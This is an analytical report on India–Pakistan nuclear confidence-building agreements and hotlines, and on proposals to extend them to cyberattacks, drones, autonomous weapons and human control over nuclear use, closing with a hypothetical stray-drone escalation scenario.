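# Proposed confidence-building measures on military AI between India and Pakistan

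## The existing agreements between India and Pakistan and their record

India and Pakistan have fought several wars since 1947, and both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. They have a small set of agreements meant to keep a crisis from turning nuclear. These cover attacks on nuclear sites, missile tests, military exercises, airspace and nuclear weapon accidents. The two countries also have two hotlines. None of the agreements mentions artificial intelligence (AI). Since about 2021, analysts and retired officials have proposed extending the agreements to cyberattacks, drones, autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) and human control over nuclear decisions. As of December 2026, there is no public sign that the two governments have agreed to any such measure.

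Agreements of this kind are usually called confidence-building measures (CBMs). Through them, rivals inform or reassure each other to lower the risk of war by mistake, without limiting how many weapons they hold. Many ideas for new CBMs come from Track II dialogues, where unofficial experts and retired officials meet. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials, who attend in a private capacity. Much of the discussion concerns nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders learn of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons.

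*AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, a 2026 commentary by the analyst Sahar Khan for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, warns about AI in the conventional forces that surround the nuclear ones. Neither country is known to have put a machine in charge of a nuclear launch. But automated air defences and AI-assisted targeting leave commanders seconds to check a threat, and people under pressure tend to trust a machine's output. A spoofed signal or a misread radar track could then bring retaliation before political leaders can intervene. Surveillance poses a slower risk. If AI makes mobile missiles and command posts easier to find in satellite and drone imagery, or if their owner merely believes that it does, the owner has a reason to act early in a crisis, before losing them. Khan reasons from incentives and cites no incident in which an AI system misled either side's commanders.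 Still, the argument explains why the proposals start from agreements about missiles and reactors, where the two states already try to prevent misreadings.

### The 1988 Non-Attack Agreement

The oldest of the nuclear agreements grew out of Pakistan's fear that India would attack its uranium enrichment plants. Soon after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan began receiving intelligence reports that India might do the same to those plants. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) recounts that Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart in 1983 that Pakistan would answer an attack with strikes on nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In December 1985, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi and President Zia-ul-Haq publicly promised not to target each other's nuclear installations. After three rounds of talks, Gandhi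 and Benazir Bhutto, by then Pakistan's prime minister, signed the agreement on 31 December 1988.

The agreement has three short articles. Article I bars each state from carrying out, encouraging or joining, directly or through others, "any action aimed at causing the destruction of, or damage to" the other's nuclear installations and facilities. The definition covers both civil and military sites. It includes power and research reactors, plants for fuel fabrication, uranium enrichment, isotope separation and reprocessing, any installation holding fresh or irradiated nuclear fuel and materials, and stores with significant quantities of radioactive material.

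The agreement does not list air bases, missile units or command posts. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan*, judged that India's strikes in May 2025 hit air and missile bases likely to have nuclear-related roles. The agreement prohibits attacks on such bases only if they also store nuclear material.

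Article II obliges each side to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January. According to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026), officials in Islamabad and New Delhi simultaneously handed over the latest lists on 1 January 2026. This was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026), and it came less than eight months after the worst fighting between the two countries in decades.

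The contents of the lists are harder to establish because only the 1999 lists are public. Mehmood found that these give coordinates in degrees and minutes but not seconds, and that for some sensitive sites they give only the position of a nearby town. Mehmood estimates that a listed site lies within a circle with a radius of three to six kilometres, which is precise enough to mark a zone to avoid but not to target the site.

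The lists are probably incomplete as well. Stimson Center's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Between India and Pakistan* (2024) counts this as a failure of implementation and notes that newly built facilities are missing. Mehmood disagrees, arguing that Article II does not demand *all* installations, so each side may leave out what it wants to keep secret, and that neither government has ever publicly accused the other of a breach. Their silence is good evidence that the arrangement suits them. But Mehmood's reading of the text is generous, since "its nuclear installations" would ordinarily mean all of them, and it leaves open whether an unlisted site is a lawful target. Mehmood suggests that a consultative commission discuss that question, but the two states have never set one up.

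The hardest case in the agreement's record emerged only in August 2026, when General Anil Chauhan, India's Chief of Defence Staff during the May 2025 fighting, spoke about Kirana Hills, a range near Sargodha that reportedly contains an underground nuclear storage facility. According to The Week's *Did Indian loitering munition hit Kirana Hills?* (2026), Chauhan stood by the air force's denial that it had targeted the hills, but India had sent many loitering munitions to the area to hunt for radars. These drones circle in search of a target and then dive onto it. They could stay up for about two hours, and one that found no target would come down and hit something. Chauhan suggested that one of them must have hit the hills. NDTV's *Weather Saved Pak's Skardu Base During Op Sindoor* reported this as a confirmed strike, probably by an Israeli-designed Harop, though Chauhan was offering a possible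 explanation for images of smoke. Pakistan's Foreign Office rejected the claim and said that no strategic asset or sensitive infrastructure had been compromised, which does not quite rule out a munition landing there.

If Chauhan's guess is right, India probably still kept to the letter of the agreement, because Article I bans actions "aimed at" damage, and a drone that came down on the wrong hill when its flight time ran out was not aimed at damaging it. But the agreement does not require either country to report or explain an accidental hit, and the explanation came fifteen months late, in a lecture by a retired officer. The episode also raises doubts about Mehmood's suggestion, made without direct evidence, that both militaries presumably feed the exchanged coordinates into their weapons as places never to strike. Either Kirana Hills was not on such a list, or the list did not control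 where a spent munition came down, or nothing hit the hills.

### The 1991 accords and the hotlines

On 6 April 1991 the two foreign secretaries, the senior civil servants in the foreign ministries, signed two further accords. One provides for advance notice of military exercises near the common border, so that neither army mistakes a drill for a mobilisation. The other prohibits airspace violations. A former Pakistani foreign secretary wrote in Dawn's *Indo-Pak CBMs* (2024) that both sides were still giving notice of exercises and troop movements and had largely respected the airspace accord despite occasional violations. That judgement predates the strikes and drone flights of May 2025.

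It is unclear whether the 1991 airspace accord covers unmanned aircraft. The question matters in practice because cross-border drone incidents are routine, according to Khan. Khan proposes a new mechanism for preventing drone incidents, with its own channel for rapid clarification, but does not suggest building on the 1991 accord.

The older of the two hotlines connects the armies' Directors General of Military Operations (DGMOs). India and Pakistan agreed to re-establish it in 1990, and it has become the working channel between the two militaries. Writing in Dawn, the former foreign secretary calls it one of two conventional measures that have worked well to prevent war. The other is the 2003 ceasefire understanding along the Line of Control, the military line that divides Kashmir. The two sides reaffirmed that understanding in February 2021.

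The line between the foreign secretaries has a much poorer record. It is meant to let them clear up misunderstandings about nuclear matters directly. The Stimson Center assessment dates it to 2004, while the former foreign secretary dates it to 2007, perhaps because a treaty that year first obliged the governments to use it. The former foreign secretary writes that it "could not be put into actual use", and the assessment finds no known crisis in which anyone used it. Neither government used it even in March 2022, when an Indian BrahMos cruise missile accidentally flew into Pakistan.

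### The 2005 agreement on missile tests

The nuclear tests of 1998 led India and Pakistan to sign a memorandum of understanding at Lahore in February 1999, which set out an agenda for nuclear confidence-building measures. The Kargil conflict later that year interrupted the work. Talks resumed in 2004, and on 3 October 2005 the foreign secretaries signed a pre-notification agreement, under which each state tells the other before it tests a missile.

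The duties are precise, as the text in Stimson Center's *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing* (2012) shows. Each side must give notice of any flight test of a surface-to-surface ballistic missile launched from land or sea. The notice must arrive at least three days before the start of a five-day window in which the test will take place. It travels through the foreign offices and high commissions, and the other side must keep it confidential. The testing state must also issue the usual public warnings to pilots and ships. The launch site must lie at least 40 km from the border or the Line of Control and the planned impact area at least 70 km from it, and the planned flight path must stay 40 km away throughout. (The scanned copy that India's Ministry of External Affairs posted, titled *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of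 Pakistan*, appears to read 75 km for the impact area; contemporary reporting gives 70.)

The notification form has blanks for the two governments and the dates, followed by a standard statement that the test complies with the distance rules. It has no space for the type of missile, its range or the launch site. An agreement like this can work between states that distrust each other because it requires them to reveal only that a launch is coming and that it is a test.

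The missile notification agreement does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power the whole way and can manoeuvre. Ballistic missiles burn their fuel in the first minutes and then follow a predictable arc. Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing. In Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact*, a Pakistani embassy official said that the limits on coverage reflected reservations on both sides, and that the hope was to move gradually toward something more comprehensive. That has not happened. Dawn reported in February 2012 that an experts' meeting had agreed to extend the agreement by another five years, but that the two sides differed over adding cruise missiles.

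Compliance has been good, with exceptions. India gave no notice of a submarine-launched ballistic missile test in 2016, which Pakistan resented. The Stimson Center assessment also faults both countries for missed notices of short-range ballistic missile tests, though it acknowledges that accounts conflict. The agreement does not exempt short-range missiles. In March 2024 Pakistan's Foreign Office complained that India had announced its Agni-5 test but missed the three-day deadline, according to The Week's *Pakistan urges India to comply with stipulated timeline of flight testing* (2024). The complaint at least shows that Pakistan was receiving notices and checking them against the agreement.

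There is weak evidence that the agreement changed behaviour. During the military standoff of 2001–2002, Pakistan tested three missiles in quick succession, alarming India and Western governments. Neither state conducted tests after the Mumbai attacks of 2008 or the Balakot crisis of 2019. The assessment does not credit the agreement for this, which is reasonable because both governments had also become more careful with nuclear signals.

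### The 2007 agreement on nuclear weapon accidents

The newest agreement, dated 21 February 2007, covers accidents that one side might mistake for an attack. The *Agreement between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan* on this subject, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each state to notify the other immediately of any accident relating to nuclear weapons under its control that could cause radioactive fallout harmful to both or create the risk of nuclear war between them. The duty applies only if radiation could cross the border or the accident has security implications for the other side. After an accident, each state must act to reduce the chance of being misinterpreted. Article 4 requires both to send urgent information over the foreign secretaries' and DGMO hotlines or another agreed link.

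The agreement does not cover accidents at civil reactors. It also leaves "accident relating to nuclear weapons" undefined, so it is doubtful that a false alarm in a warning system would count if no warhead were damaged or moved. Mishra and Ahmed (2014), an Indian and a Pakistani researcher, argued in *Cooperative Measures to Support the Indo-Pak Agreement on Reducing Risk from Accidents* that the duty to pass on "relevant information" means little until the two sides decide what that information is and who receives it. No accident has been reported, so these provisions have not been tested.

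The 2005 agreement renews itself every five years unless a party decides otherwise. There is no public sign that either has, so its current term should run to October 2030. It is less certain that the 2007 agreement is still in force, because its five-year term can be extended only if both sides agree. They agreed in 2012 and again in 2017. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (2017), from Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announced a term lasting to 2022. Dawn reported that the old term had ended the day before and that India conveyed its consent by diplomatic note. No public notice of a 2022 extension has come to light. The former foreign secretary wrote in July 2024 that both agreements "remain operational", which suggests that the two governments renewed the 2007 agreement without announcing it or that both still treat it as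 binding. If they did renew it in 2022, the term ends in February 2027.

### Monitoring and review

The Stimson Center assessment grades the three nuclear agreements and the foreign secretaries' hotline on nine parameters: scope, regularity, transparency, communication, monitoring, irreversibility, follow-through, "diffused reciprocity" (whether one concession leads to others) and a mechanism to review implementation. It does not cover the 1991 accords. It gives its best marks to the regular exchange of lists and, with caveats, to missile notices. It describes scope as narrow in every case where it rates it, and every measure scores "no" or "none" on the last four parameters.

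The mark of "None" for follow-through is harsh, given that the two countries have exchanged lists every year, even if the lists are partial. The mark for review also needs qualifying, because Article 8 of the 2005 agreement requires annual consultations on how it is working and on possible amendments, although these meetings stopped when official nuclear talks lapsed. The assessment is clearly right about monitoring. None of the agreements provides for inspection or any other joint check, and each government relies on the other's word and its own intelligence.

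The lack of regular oversight dates from the first negotiation, in 1986–1988, when Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contacts to oversee the Non-Attack Agreement. India considered the clause redundant because the two countries would already exchange lists of nuclear facilities each year. It also feared that Pakistan would use the clause to introduce mutual inspections of those facilities, which Pakistan had long proposed. Pakistan denied any such aim and then, Mehmood writes, gave up the clause to finish the agreement. In the Lahore memorandum of 1999, the two countries recognised the need for a body to review all the agreements. Negotiators discussed one between 2004 and 2008 but did not create it.

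## Extending the non-attack and missile-test agreements to cyberattacks, drones and autonomous weapons

Most proposals to extend existing agreements to newer weapons start with the two that have the best records. Analysts want the 1988 Non-Attack Agreement to cover cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the 2005 agreement on missile tests to cover cruise and hypersonic missiles. A separate proposal would keep fully autonomous weapons out of the region.

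### A ban on cyberattacks against nuclear command

An intruder in a command network could delay an order or plant a false warning. Khan argues in the APLN commentary that leaders who suspect either may act quickly rather than risk paralysis. AI adds to the danger by speeding up the search for software flaws and making deception more effective.

The fullest proposal for a ban is in *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies in South Asia* (2025), a report by the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank that had brought Indian and Pakistani experts together for two meetings. One chapter proposes an explicit ban on cyber intrusions into nuclear command and control systems and critical infrastructure. Each government would have to notify the other of any suspected cyber threat, and the two would agree in advance how to consult and de-escalate. A later chapter, by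 Rabia Akhtar, Ruhee Neog, Hina Pandey and Adil Sultan, describes a promise not to use cyber weapons to weaken the other side's ability to retaliate, above all by attacking its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The promise would also cover the satellites that NC3 relies on, and some participants wanted to add data centres of national importance.

A ban on intrusions would outlaw spying on a command network, but a ban on weakening the other side's forces would allow spying that does no damage.

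The duty to notify has a Cold War precedent in a 1971 agreement that required the United States and the Soviet Union to tell each other immediately about interference with their missile warning systems, as Alberque, Pomper and colleagues recount in *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026). The 2007 India–Pakistan agreement covers only accidents with a state's own nuclear weapons. A government that reports an intrusion shows the suspected intruder what its defenders can detect and loses the chance to watch what the intruder does next. Governments would probably stay silent about most intrusions and report one only when silence looked more dangerous, for instance when warning data seemed false during a crisis.

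Khan proposes a looser version, an informal understanding that India and Pakistan would not aim cyber operations at infrastructure "adjacent" to nuclear command and control. Khan leaves the term undefined, but the concern is with systems that also serve conventional forces, such as communications and early warning. The understanding would need no treaty text, ratification or lists, and in Khan's view it requires the two sides to recognise a shared vulnerability but not to trust each other deeply. It would also protect the systems that an attacker is most likely to hit without realising their nuclear role. But each side would have to guess what the other counts as adjacent, and a telephone exchange that carries both nuclear orders and ordinary army traffic looks from outside like any other exchange. Violations would also be harder to detect than violations of the 2003 ceasefire, which was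 an informal understanding too, because both armies can hear when the other fires.

Mehmood focuses instead on the reactors, enrichment plants and other sites that the 1988 agreement already protects. India and Pakistan could sign a separate ban on disruptive cyberattacks against these sites, or simply agree that the existing prohibition covers digital as well as physical attacks.

### What the 1988 text already covers

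The 1988 agreement, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988), prohibits "any action" aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation and does not mention any weapon. Whether it covers a new kind of attack therefore depends on whether the target meets the agreement's definition of an installation and whether the attacker is trying to damage it.

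The non-attack agreement prohibits sending an AI-guided drone against a reactor on the other state's list as plainly as it prohibits a bombing raid, however the drone navigates. The case is different if the drone selected the reactor on its own. An autonomous weapon sent to hunt air-defence radars might attack one that guards a nuclear plant, or mistake part of the plant for a radar. The state that launched it could then truthfully say that nobody had aimed at the reactor. The possible hit on Kirana Hills in May 2025 raised the same doubt about intent.

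The non-attack agreement could be amended to require each side to keep weapons that choose their own targets away from every listed site. The coordinates the two sides already exchange are precise enough for programmers to mark exclusion zones in a drone's software. This safeguard would fail if jamming prevented the drone from determining its position.

Malware that wrecks the same reactor's pumps is probably covered too. Mehmood cites Stuxnet, the malware that attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2010, as proof that code can break nuclear equipment. The 1988 agreement is also worded more broadly than the Treaty of Pelindaba, which made Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Pelindaba forbids action aimed at "an armed attack by conventional or other means" on nuclear installations, as Akhtar and Neog note in *Through the Sands of Time* (2024). The India–Pakistan agreement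 uses the word "attack" only in its title. Its ban also extends to indirect involvement, so a government could not evade it by using freelance hackers.

The non-attack agreement may not cover malware that causes no physical damage. Such malware might force a reactor into a safe shutdown or wipe the plant's records, and the two governments could disagree about whether that counts as damage. The informal understanding that Mehmood suggests could settle the question without amending the agreement.

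The non-attack agreement does not cover a silent intrusion into a command network. Its definition says that nuclear installations "include" the types listed, which leaves a little room for argument, but everything on the list handles nuclear or radioactive material, and a communications network does not. An intruder who only reads and copies data is also not trying to cause damage, which is what the agreement prohibits. India and Pakistan would need new wording to protect command networks and to specify whether the ban covers entering them or only disrupting them.

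### Objections to a cyber ban

A government that finds malware in a command network may not know who put it there. Its rival can deny responsibility but cannot prove the denial, even if it is true. The malware could also have come from an outsider trying to cause trouble. Participants in BASIC's second meeting worried that non-state groups could use new technology to draw India and Pakistan into escalation.

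The duty to consult is the best answer to the problem of attribution, because a government can ask about an intrusion before it knows who is responsible. Mehmood suggests that the two sides agree on which kinds of cyber event they want to discuss, and notes that the United States and Russia use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers for such exchanges. A government could easily issue a false denial, and Akhtar, Neog, Pandey and Sultan accept in their BASIC chapter that Indian and Pakistani leaders would wonder whether they could rely on the ban in an intense crisis. Still, a prompt denial with some technical detail would give leaders a reason to wait before treating a failed system as the start of an attack.

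Spying is a harder problem because the same access to a network can be used for espionage or sabotage. Mehmood suggests that the two states could tolerate espionage as long as it does not prepare for a disruptive attack. But a defender who discovers a hidden way into a network has to guess its purpose, and in a crisis will assume the worst. A flat ban on entering NC3 would be easier to apply, but it would require both intelligence services to stop spying on what they most want to know about, and neither could check that the other had stopped.

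Under the 1988 agreement, each side gives the other a list of places to avoid, but a list of command posts would be very useful to an attacker. Critics already complain that the present lists could help a state that wanted to strike first. Mehmood replies that the lists are selective and imprecise by design, but neither feature would do much to protect a network. Rounding off a map reference would not hide it, and a description exact enough to protect it would also show a hacker where to look. If its owner leaves it off the list, the other side will not know to avoid it.

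A cyber ban would probably have to define protected systems by their function, with a phrase such as "systems used to command nuclear forces", instead of listing them. Each side would then have to judge for itself what a network is for, and the same difficulty arises with Khan's "adjacent" systems.

Some of the resistance is more about reopening a treaty that works than about cyber. Akhtar and Neog argued in 2024 that the agreement's narrow scope had been critical to its success, and that widening it could make it too cumbersome to be useful or too broad to enforce. A year later, both helped write the BASIC chapter that sets out the proposal to widen it. The two positions are compatible if the new rules go into a separate document. Mehmood favours a separate document for all additions because renegotiation could put the original agreement at risk. The 1988 text also has no amendment procedure.

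A separate document would also be more likely to succeed if it covered less. Participants in BASIC's second meeting warned that a ban covering NC3 and satellites might be exceptionally difficult to achieve at present. Some also said that India regards anti-satellite weapons as vital to its national interest. Negotiators could drop satellites and data centres and still keep NC3, which matters most in a nuclear crisis.

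### Cruise and hypersonic missiles

The proposal to widen the 2005 missile-test agreement predates the current worry about AI. BASIC's *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (2024) recommended adding tests of cruise missiles and hypersonic cruise missiles. Because their paths are hard to predict, the other side may misread a test as an attack, or a conventional missile as a nuclear one. Hypersonic cruise missiles also fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cruising for a Bruising* also recommends including cruise missiles. It notes that both countries have developed norms for testing ballistic missiles carefully, with India firing mostly into the Bay of Bengal and Pakistan mostly out to sea, but have none for cruise missiles.

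India and Pakistan have each proposed adding cruise missiles to the missile-test agreement, but at different times. In August 2005 a Pakistani foreign ministry spokesman said that India had rejected Pakistan's proposal to include them, and that India had not known at the time that Pakistan had any, according to DefenceTalk's *Indian insistence kept cruise missiles out* (2005). By June 2011 India was proposing the change, at talks between the foreign secretaries, as Tikoo and Laskar reported in *Cruise missile launches come under Indo-Pak CBMs* (2011). Neither delegation made a firm commitment, despite the article's headline.

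Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) explains why the missile-test agreement did not change even after the accidental BrahMos launch of 2022. The accident did not become a crisis, and India preferred to correct its own procedures rather than seem to concede a point to Pakistan. India also presents its cruise missiles as conventional weapons, while Pakistan has nuclear-capable ones. Including cruise missiles in an agreement written for nuclear delivery systems would blur the distinction India wants to keep between its conventional and nuclear weapons.

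This explanation is plausible for 2022, but it does not account for India making the proposal itself in 2011. The two states could also keep the distinction if they extended the agreement. The 2005 form has no question about warheads, and they could put cruise missiles in a separate agreement, as they did with conventional military exercises in 1991.

Adding the words "and cruise" would still leave out the air-launched version of the BrahMos, because the agreement covers only missiles launched from land or sea. It is also unclear whether the agreement covers hypersonic gliders, because it does not define "ballistic missile". A rocket lifts a glider much as it would a ballistic warhead, but the glider then manoeuvres towards its target.

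Alberque and colleagues identify other gaps. The agreement omits anti-satellite and surface-to-air missiles and, by their reading, missiles fired from submerged submarines. If that reading is right, India may have had no duty to announce the 2016 test that Pakistan resented.

*Launching an Expanded Missile Flight Test Notification Regime*, a 2017 South Asian Voices article by the analyst Frank O'Donnell, makes a more ambitious proposal to join the India–Pakistan agreement to those between the United States and Russia and between Russia and China, and to expand all three. Alberque and colleagues object that O'Donnell assumes China values missile notifications, despite ample evidence that it does not. They find that modest, clearly defined bilateral agreements have lasted, while broad and intrusive schemes have often failed. Given that record, an India–Pakistan extension limited to cruise missiles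 seems more likely to succeed.

### Notices for drones and autonomous weapons

Few, if any, proposals would add drones, swarms or autonomous weapons by name to the 2005 missile-test agreement. BASIC's 2025 report suggests covering "other advanced technologies", which could include them, but its example is the hypersonic cruise missile. This may be partly because some of these weapons are hard to classify. IPRI (2025), a think tank in Islamabad, points out that arms control usually regulates separate categories such as drones, missiles and conventional munitions, and that it is unclear where a swarm belongs.

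An extension would require rewriting most of the wording in the existing form, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs.

| Entry on the 2005 form | For a test of an autonomous weapon |
|---|---|
| Names of the two governments | No change. |
| Type of weapon, printed as a land- or sea-launched surface-to-surface ballistic missile | The two sides would need an agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, or would have to let the testing state decide what counts. Air-launched weapons would need to be included. |
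| First and last day of the test period | Dates work for a flight trial. They do not capture tests in simulation or software changes between flights. |
| Statement that the launch site is far enough from the border | This could stay, perhaps with shorter distances for small drones. |
| Statement that the planned impact area is far enough from the border | A weapon that searches for its target has no fixed impact point. The notice could give the limits of the search area and the longest possible flight time. |
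| Statement that the planned flight path stays away from the border | The limits of the search area would serve here too. |

Some additions could come from the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary international arrangement on ballistic missiles and space launches. Notices under the code should state the general class of missile, the launch area and the planned direction. India subscribes to the code but Pakistan does not, so India has already agreed to tell other subscribers more than the 2005 missile-test agreement requires it to tell Pakistan.

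A notice for a swarm should also give the number of drones. The 2005 agreement allows several launches in one test period, which Alberque and colleagues warn can feed fears of a surprise attack disguised as a test. A swarm of a hundred drones would increase that fear.

The testing state could add to its notice that a human operator can stop the weapon at any time, but the other side would have no way to confirm this. Its radar crews could still use the rest of the notice, which would give the number of drones and the area and dates of the flights.

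### Why software is harder to check than a missile

A government that receives notice of a missile test under the 2005 agreement can check much of it without entering the other country. Satellites can detect the heat of the launch, radars can follow the flight, and the government can compare the confidential notice with the public warnings to pilots and ships. It also has some chance of noticing an unannounced test.

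A satellite photograph would not reveal a change in a drone's software, and a test flight might not either. IPRI describes arrangements for supervising swarms in which an operator has up to thirty seconds to intervene. In a drone built that way, the length of the pause could be a software setting. Changing it from thirty seconds to zero would make the drone fully autonomous without altering its shape, radio equipment or radar signature.

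Inspection would be of limited help. A state that showed inspectors its code would reveal military secrets, and the inspectors would still not know whether the drones in the field ran that code. A demonstration would show only how a drone behaved that day. Engineers could seal a record of the approved software inside each drone, but inspectors would then need regular access to the drones, and India and Pakistan do not let each other inspect even declared civil reactors under their agreements. Cyber weapons would be even harder to inspect because they need no airframe or launch site and their owner can copy or delete them in seconds.

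Rules about autonomous weapons are easier to check when they cover what others can see, such as where drones fly, how many fly together and how close they come to a border or a listed nuclear site. For a rule about how much a weapon decides for itself, others would have to rely almost entirely on what the owner told them.

### A regional ban on fully autonomous weapons

Participants in BASIC's second meeting nevertheless discussed such a rule, under which states would agree not to deploy fully autonomous weapons in South Asia. They accepted that restraint was desirable but saw obstacles. Parts of the region are disputed between India and Pakistan or between India and China, so an agreement about where a state may deploy weapons would raise questions of sovereignty. The weapons also have no accepted definition, and the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons had made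 limited progress because of disagreements over definitions, law and ethics. India and Pakistan would face the same disagreements, and including China would make them harder to resolve. BASIC still argues that a regional agreement would become more necessary if the UN talks failed.

An agreement on autonomous weapons would have to define them, and the definition could cover weapons already in use. The loitering munitions that India used in May 2025 were autonomous weapons by most definitions if they were allowed to select and attack a radar without an operator's approval. India would presumably insist on a definition that excluded them. Pakistan might want the same, since its air force practised with strike drones and loitering munitions in an AI-enabled exercise in February 2026, according to Khan. A ban on deployment would also leave both countries free to develop and store the weapons,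 and a software update could turn an ordinary drone into a prohibited one in the first hours of a crisis.

India and Pakistan take opposing positions in the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons. Khan, writing in March 2026, describes Pakistan as one of the more vocal supporters of legally binding limits. Pakistan argues that humans must keep meaningful control over these weapons and that unrestricted autonomy is destabilising between lasting rivals. India resists categorical bans and prefers flexible, non-binding norms. It says that states should use such weapons responsibly under existing humanitarian law.

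Under a regional ban, India would have to accept from Pakistan a kind of rule that it resists at the UN. The ban would also not cover China unless China joined, and Indian participants in the BASIC meeting cited China as a main reason for India's investment in these technologies.

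## Hotlines for AI-related incidents and pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

Some proposals are more modest than new limits on weapons. They include a hotline call when an AI system malfunctions, a delay before air defences fire at more targets, and a public pledge that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan already have hotlines, and how they used them in 2022 and 2025 gives a fair idea of what a new one would add.

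### The hotlines in March 2022 and May 2025

On the evening of 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile. It turned towards Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu, 124 km inside the country, about seven minutes after Pakistani radar first detected it. It damaged property but killed nobody. Pakistan tracked the missile but did not shoot it down.

India did not call Pakistan on either hotline. Pakistan's military described the intrusion to the press the next day. India's defence ministry did not admit the launch until 11 March, when it blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. An air force inquiry later found that officers had not followed standard procedures, and in August the government dismissed three of them.

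A better hotline would not have helped after the BrahMos launch, because India already had two and used neither. No agreement clearly required it to use them. The 2007 agreement requires urgent notice of accidents with nuclear weapons, but India treats the BrahMos as a conventional missile. India's need to find out what had happened might explain a delay of an hour, but it hardly explains the two days of silence.

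The DGMO hotline between the two armies worked better in May 2025, though late. India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May in response to a massacre of tourists in Kashmir, and four days of fighting followed. Both sides used drones on a larger scale than in their earlier fighting. India's military said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones at 36 places in one night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian ones. India's DGMO, Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that Pakistan had rebuffed an attempt to make contact just after the first strikes. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's DGMO telephoned Ghai, and they agreed to stop all firing within about an hour and a half. Each government accused the other of violations that evening, but the ceasefire held, and the two officers spoke again on 12 May.

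India and Pakistan disagree about how much credit the hotline deserves. Pakistan thanked the United States for mediating, while India insists that the two armies settled the matter directly. Either way, the call worked once both governments wanted to stop fighting. There is no public evidence that anyone used the line during the fighting to ask what a particular drone was doing, which is the use now proposed.

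### Proposals for new channels

Participants in BASIC's second meeting strongly favoured better crisis communication. Some wanted to extend the existing hotlines to cover AI and cyber risks. Others wanted a separate mechanism, such as a "Cyber-Nuclear Hotline" on which each side could ask about a suspected threat as it unfolded. They also suggested an official working group on AI and misinformation.

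The proposal would use the DGMO hotline both to discuss worries about how the other side is building AI into its forces, including its nuclear decision-making, and to explain incidents. The DGMOs are poorly placed for the discussions because they run army operations, and in Pakistan a separate body, the Strategic Plans Division, manages the nuclear weapons. They are better suited to explaining incidents, although they might hear of them late. The missile that strayed in 2022 belonged to India's air force, so the Indian DGMO would have had to learn of the accident from another service before calling.

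Khan's APLN commentary proposes a hotline dedicated to drone incidents. Khan argues that the existing hotlines were designed on the assumption that people have time to work out who did what, whereas a future incident may involve swarms, false radar tracks or overconfident identification by a computer. India and Pakistan would also agree on procedures for establishing whose drone had crossed the border and for de-escalating afterwards.

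The channel would need a threshold for reporting drones, because they cross this border all the time and smugglers and militants fly some of them. The number will probably grow. The retired Indian general Syed Ata Hasnain writes in *Beyond Conventional War* that a Turkish company agreed in September 2026 to supply Pakistan with 100,000 small attack drones over three years. If officers had to call about every quadcopter, they would soon start ignoring the calls. A workable rule might cover only military drones above a certain size, or any drone near a listed nuclear site. Even then, if one side denied that a drone was its own, the other could not tell from the call whether the denial was true.

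The most obvious use of a trusted hotline is against impersonation. Dawn reported in December 2008 that a hoax caller posing as India's foreign minister had threatened Pakistan's president during the Mumbai attacks the previous month, and that Pakistan had put its air force on high alert. Voice-cloning software makes this kind of hoax much easier, but a call between officers who know each other could expose it within minutes.

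Khan's other proposal, "pause and verify", is an internal rule for automated air defences. When an alert is ambiguous, the system would need a second confirmation before adding new targets to those it was already engaging. Under a supplementary bilateral protocol, the two militaries would quickly tell each other after an incident which systems had fired, what had been faked and what had been misidentified.

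India has its own reason to want such a rule. In February 2019, during the Balakot crisis, an Indian air-defence missile shot down an Indian Air Force helicopter near Srinagar, killing the six people on board and a civilian on the ground. An automated system could make the same mistake faster than people did.

### The 2022 accident with a drone instead of a missile

If an Indian surveillance drone strayed into Pakistani territory guarded by an automated air-defence network, it would take about forty minutes at 180 km/h to cover the 124 km that the BrahMos missile crossed in less than four.

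1. **The drone stops responding.** Its navigation fails near the border and it flies west. Its operators soon know that they have lost it. The drone hotline would be most useful now: India could give the drone's position and heading, say whether it was armed, and tell Pakistan to shoot it down. The duty officer would need standing permission to make that call. If the officer had to wait for a minister's approval, the drone could be on the ground before the telephone rang.

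2. **Pakistani radar detects it.** The network classifies the drone as an attacker and fires within seconds. Unless India has already called, no hotline can act in time. Khan's pause would not apply either, since it covers only the widening of targets. This matters little, because a lost drone is cheap and has no crew.

3. **The network widens its targets.** It links the drone to other tracks, such as Indian fighters patrolling on their own side of the border or false signals created by jamming. Pause-and-verify would act here, by making an officer or a second radar confirm the new targets. A call that began at this point would probably end after the missiles had left their launchers.

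4. **A missile hits an Indian fighter.** It is too late for the pause. The DGMOs could still talk, and the protocol for explaining incidents would give them something to say. But Pakistan would have to admit that its air defences had made a mistake, and India would have to believe it while mourning a pilot.

5. **The fighting reaches bases with nuclear roles.** Only now would a pledge of human control over nuclear weapons apply, and leaders would be deciding with a picture of events that machines had helped to get wrong.

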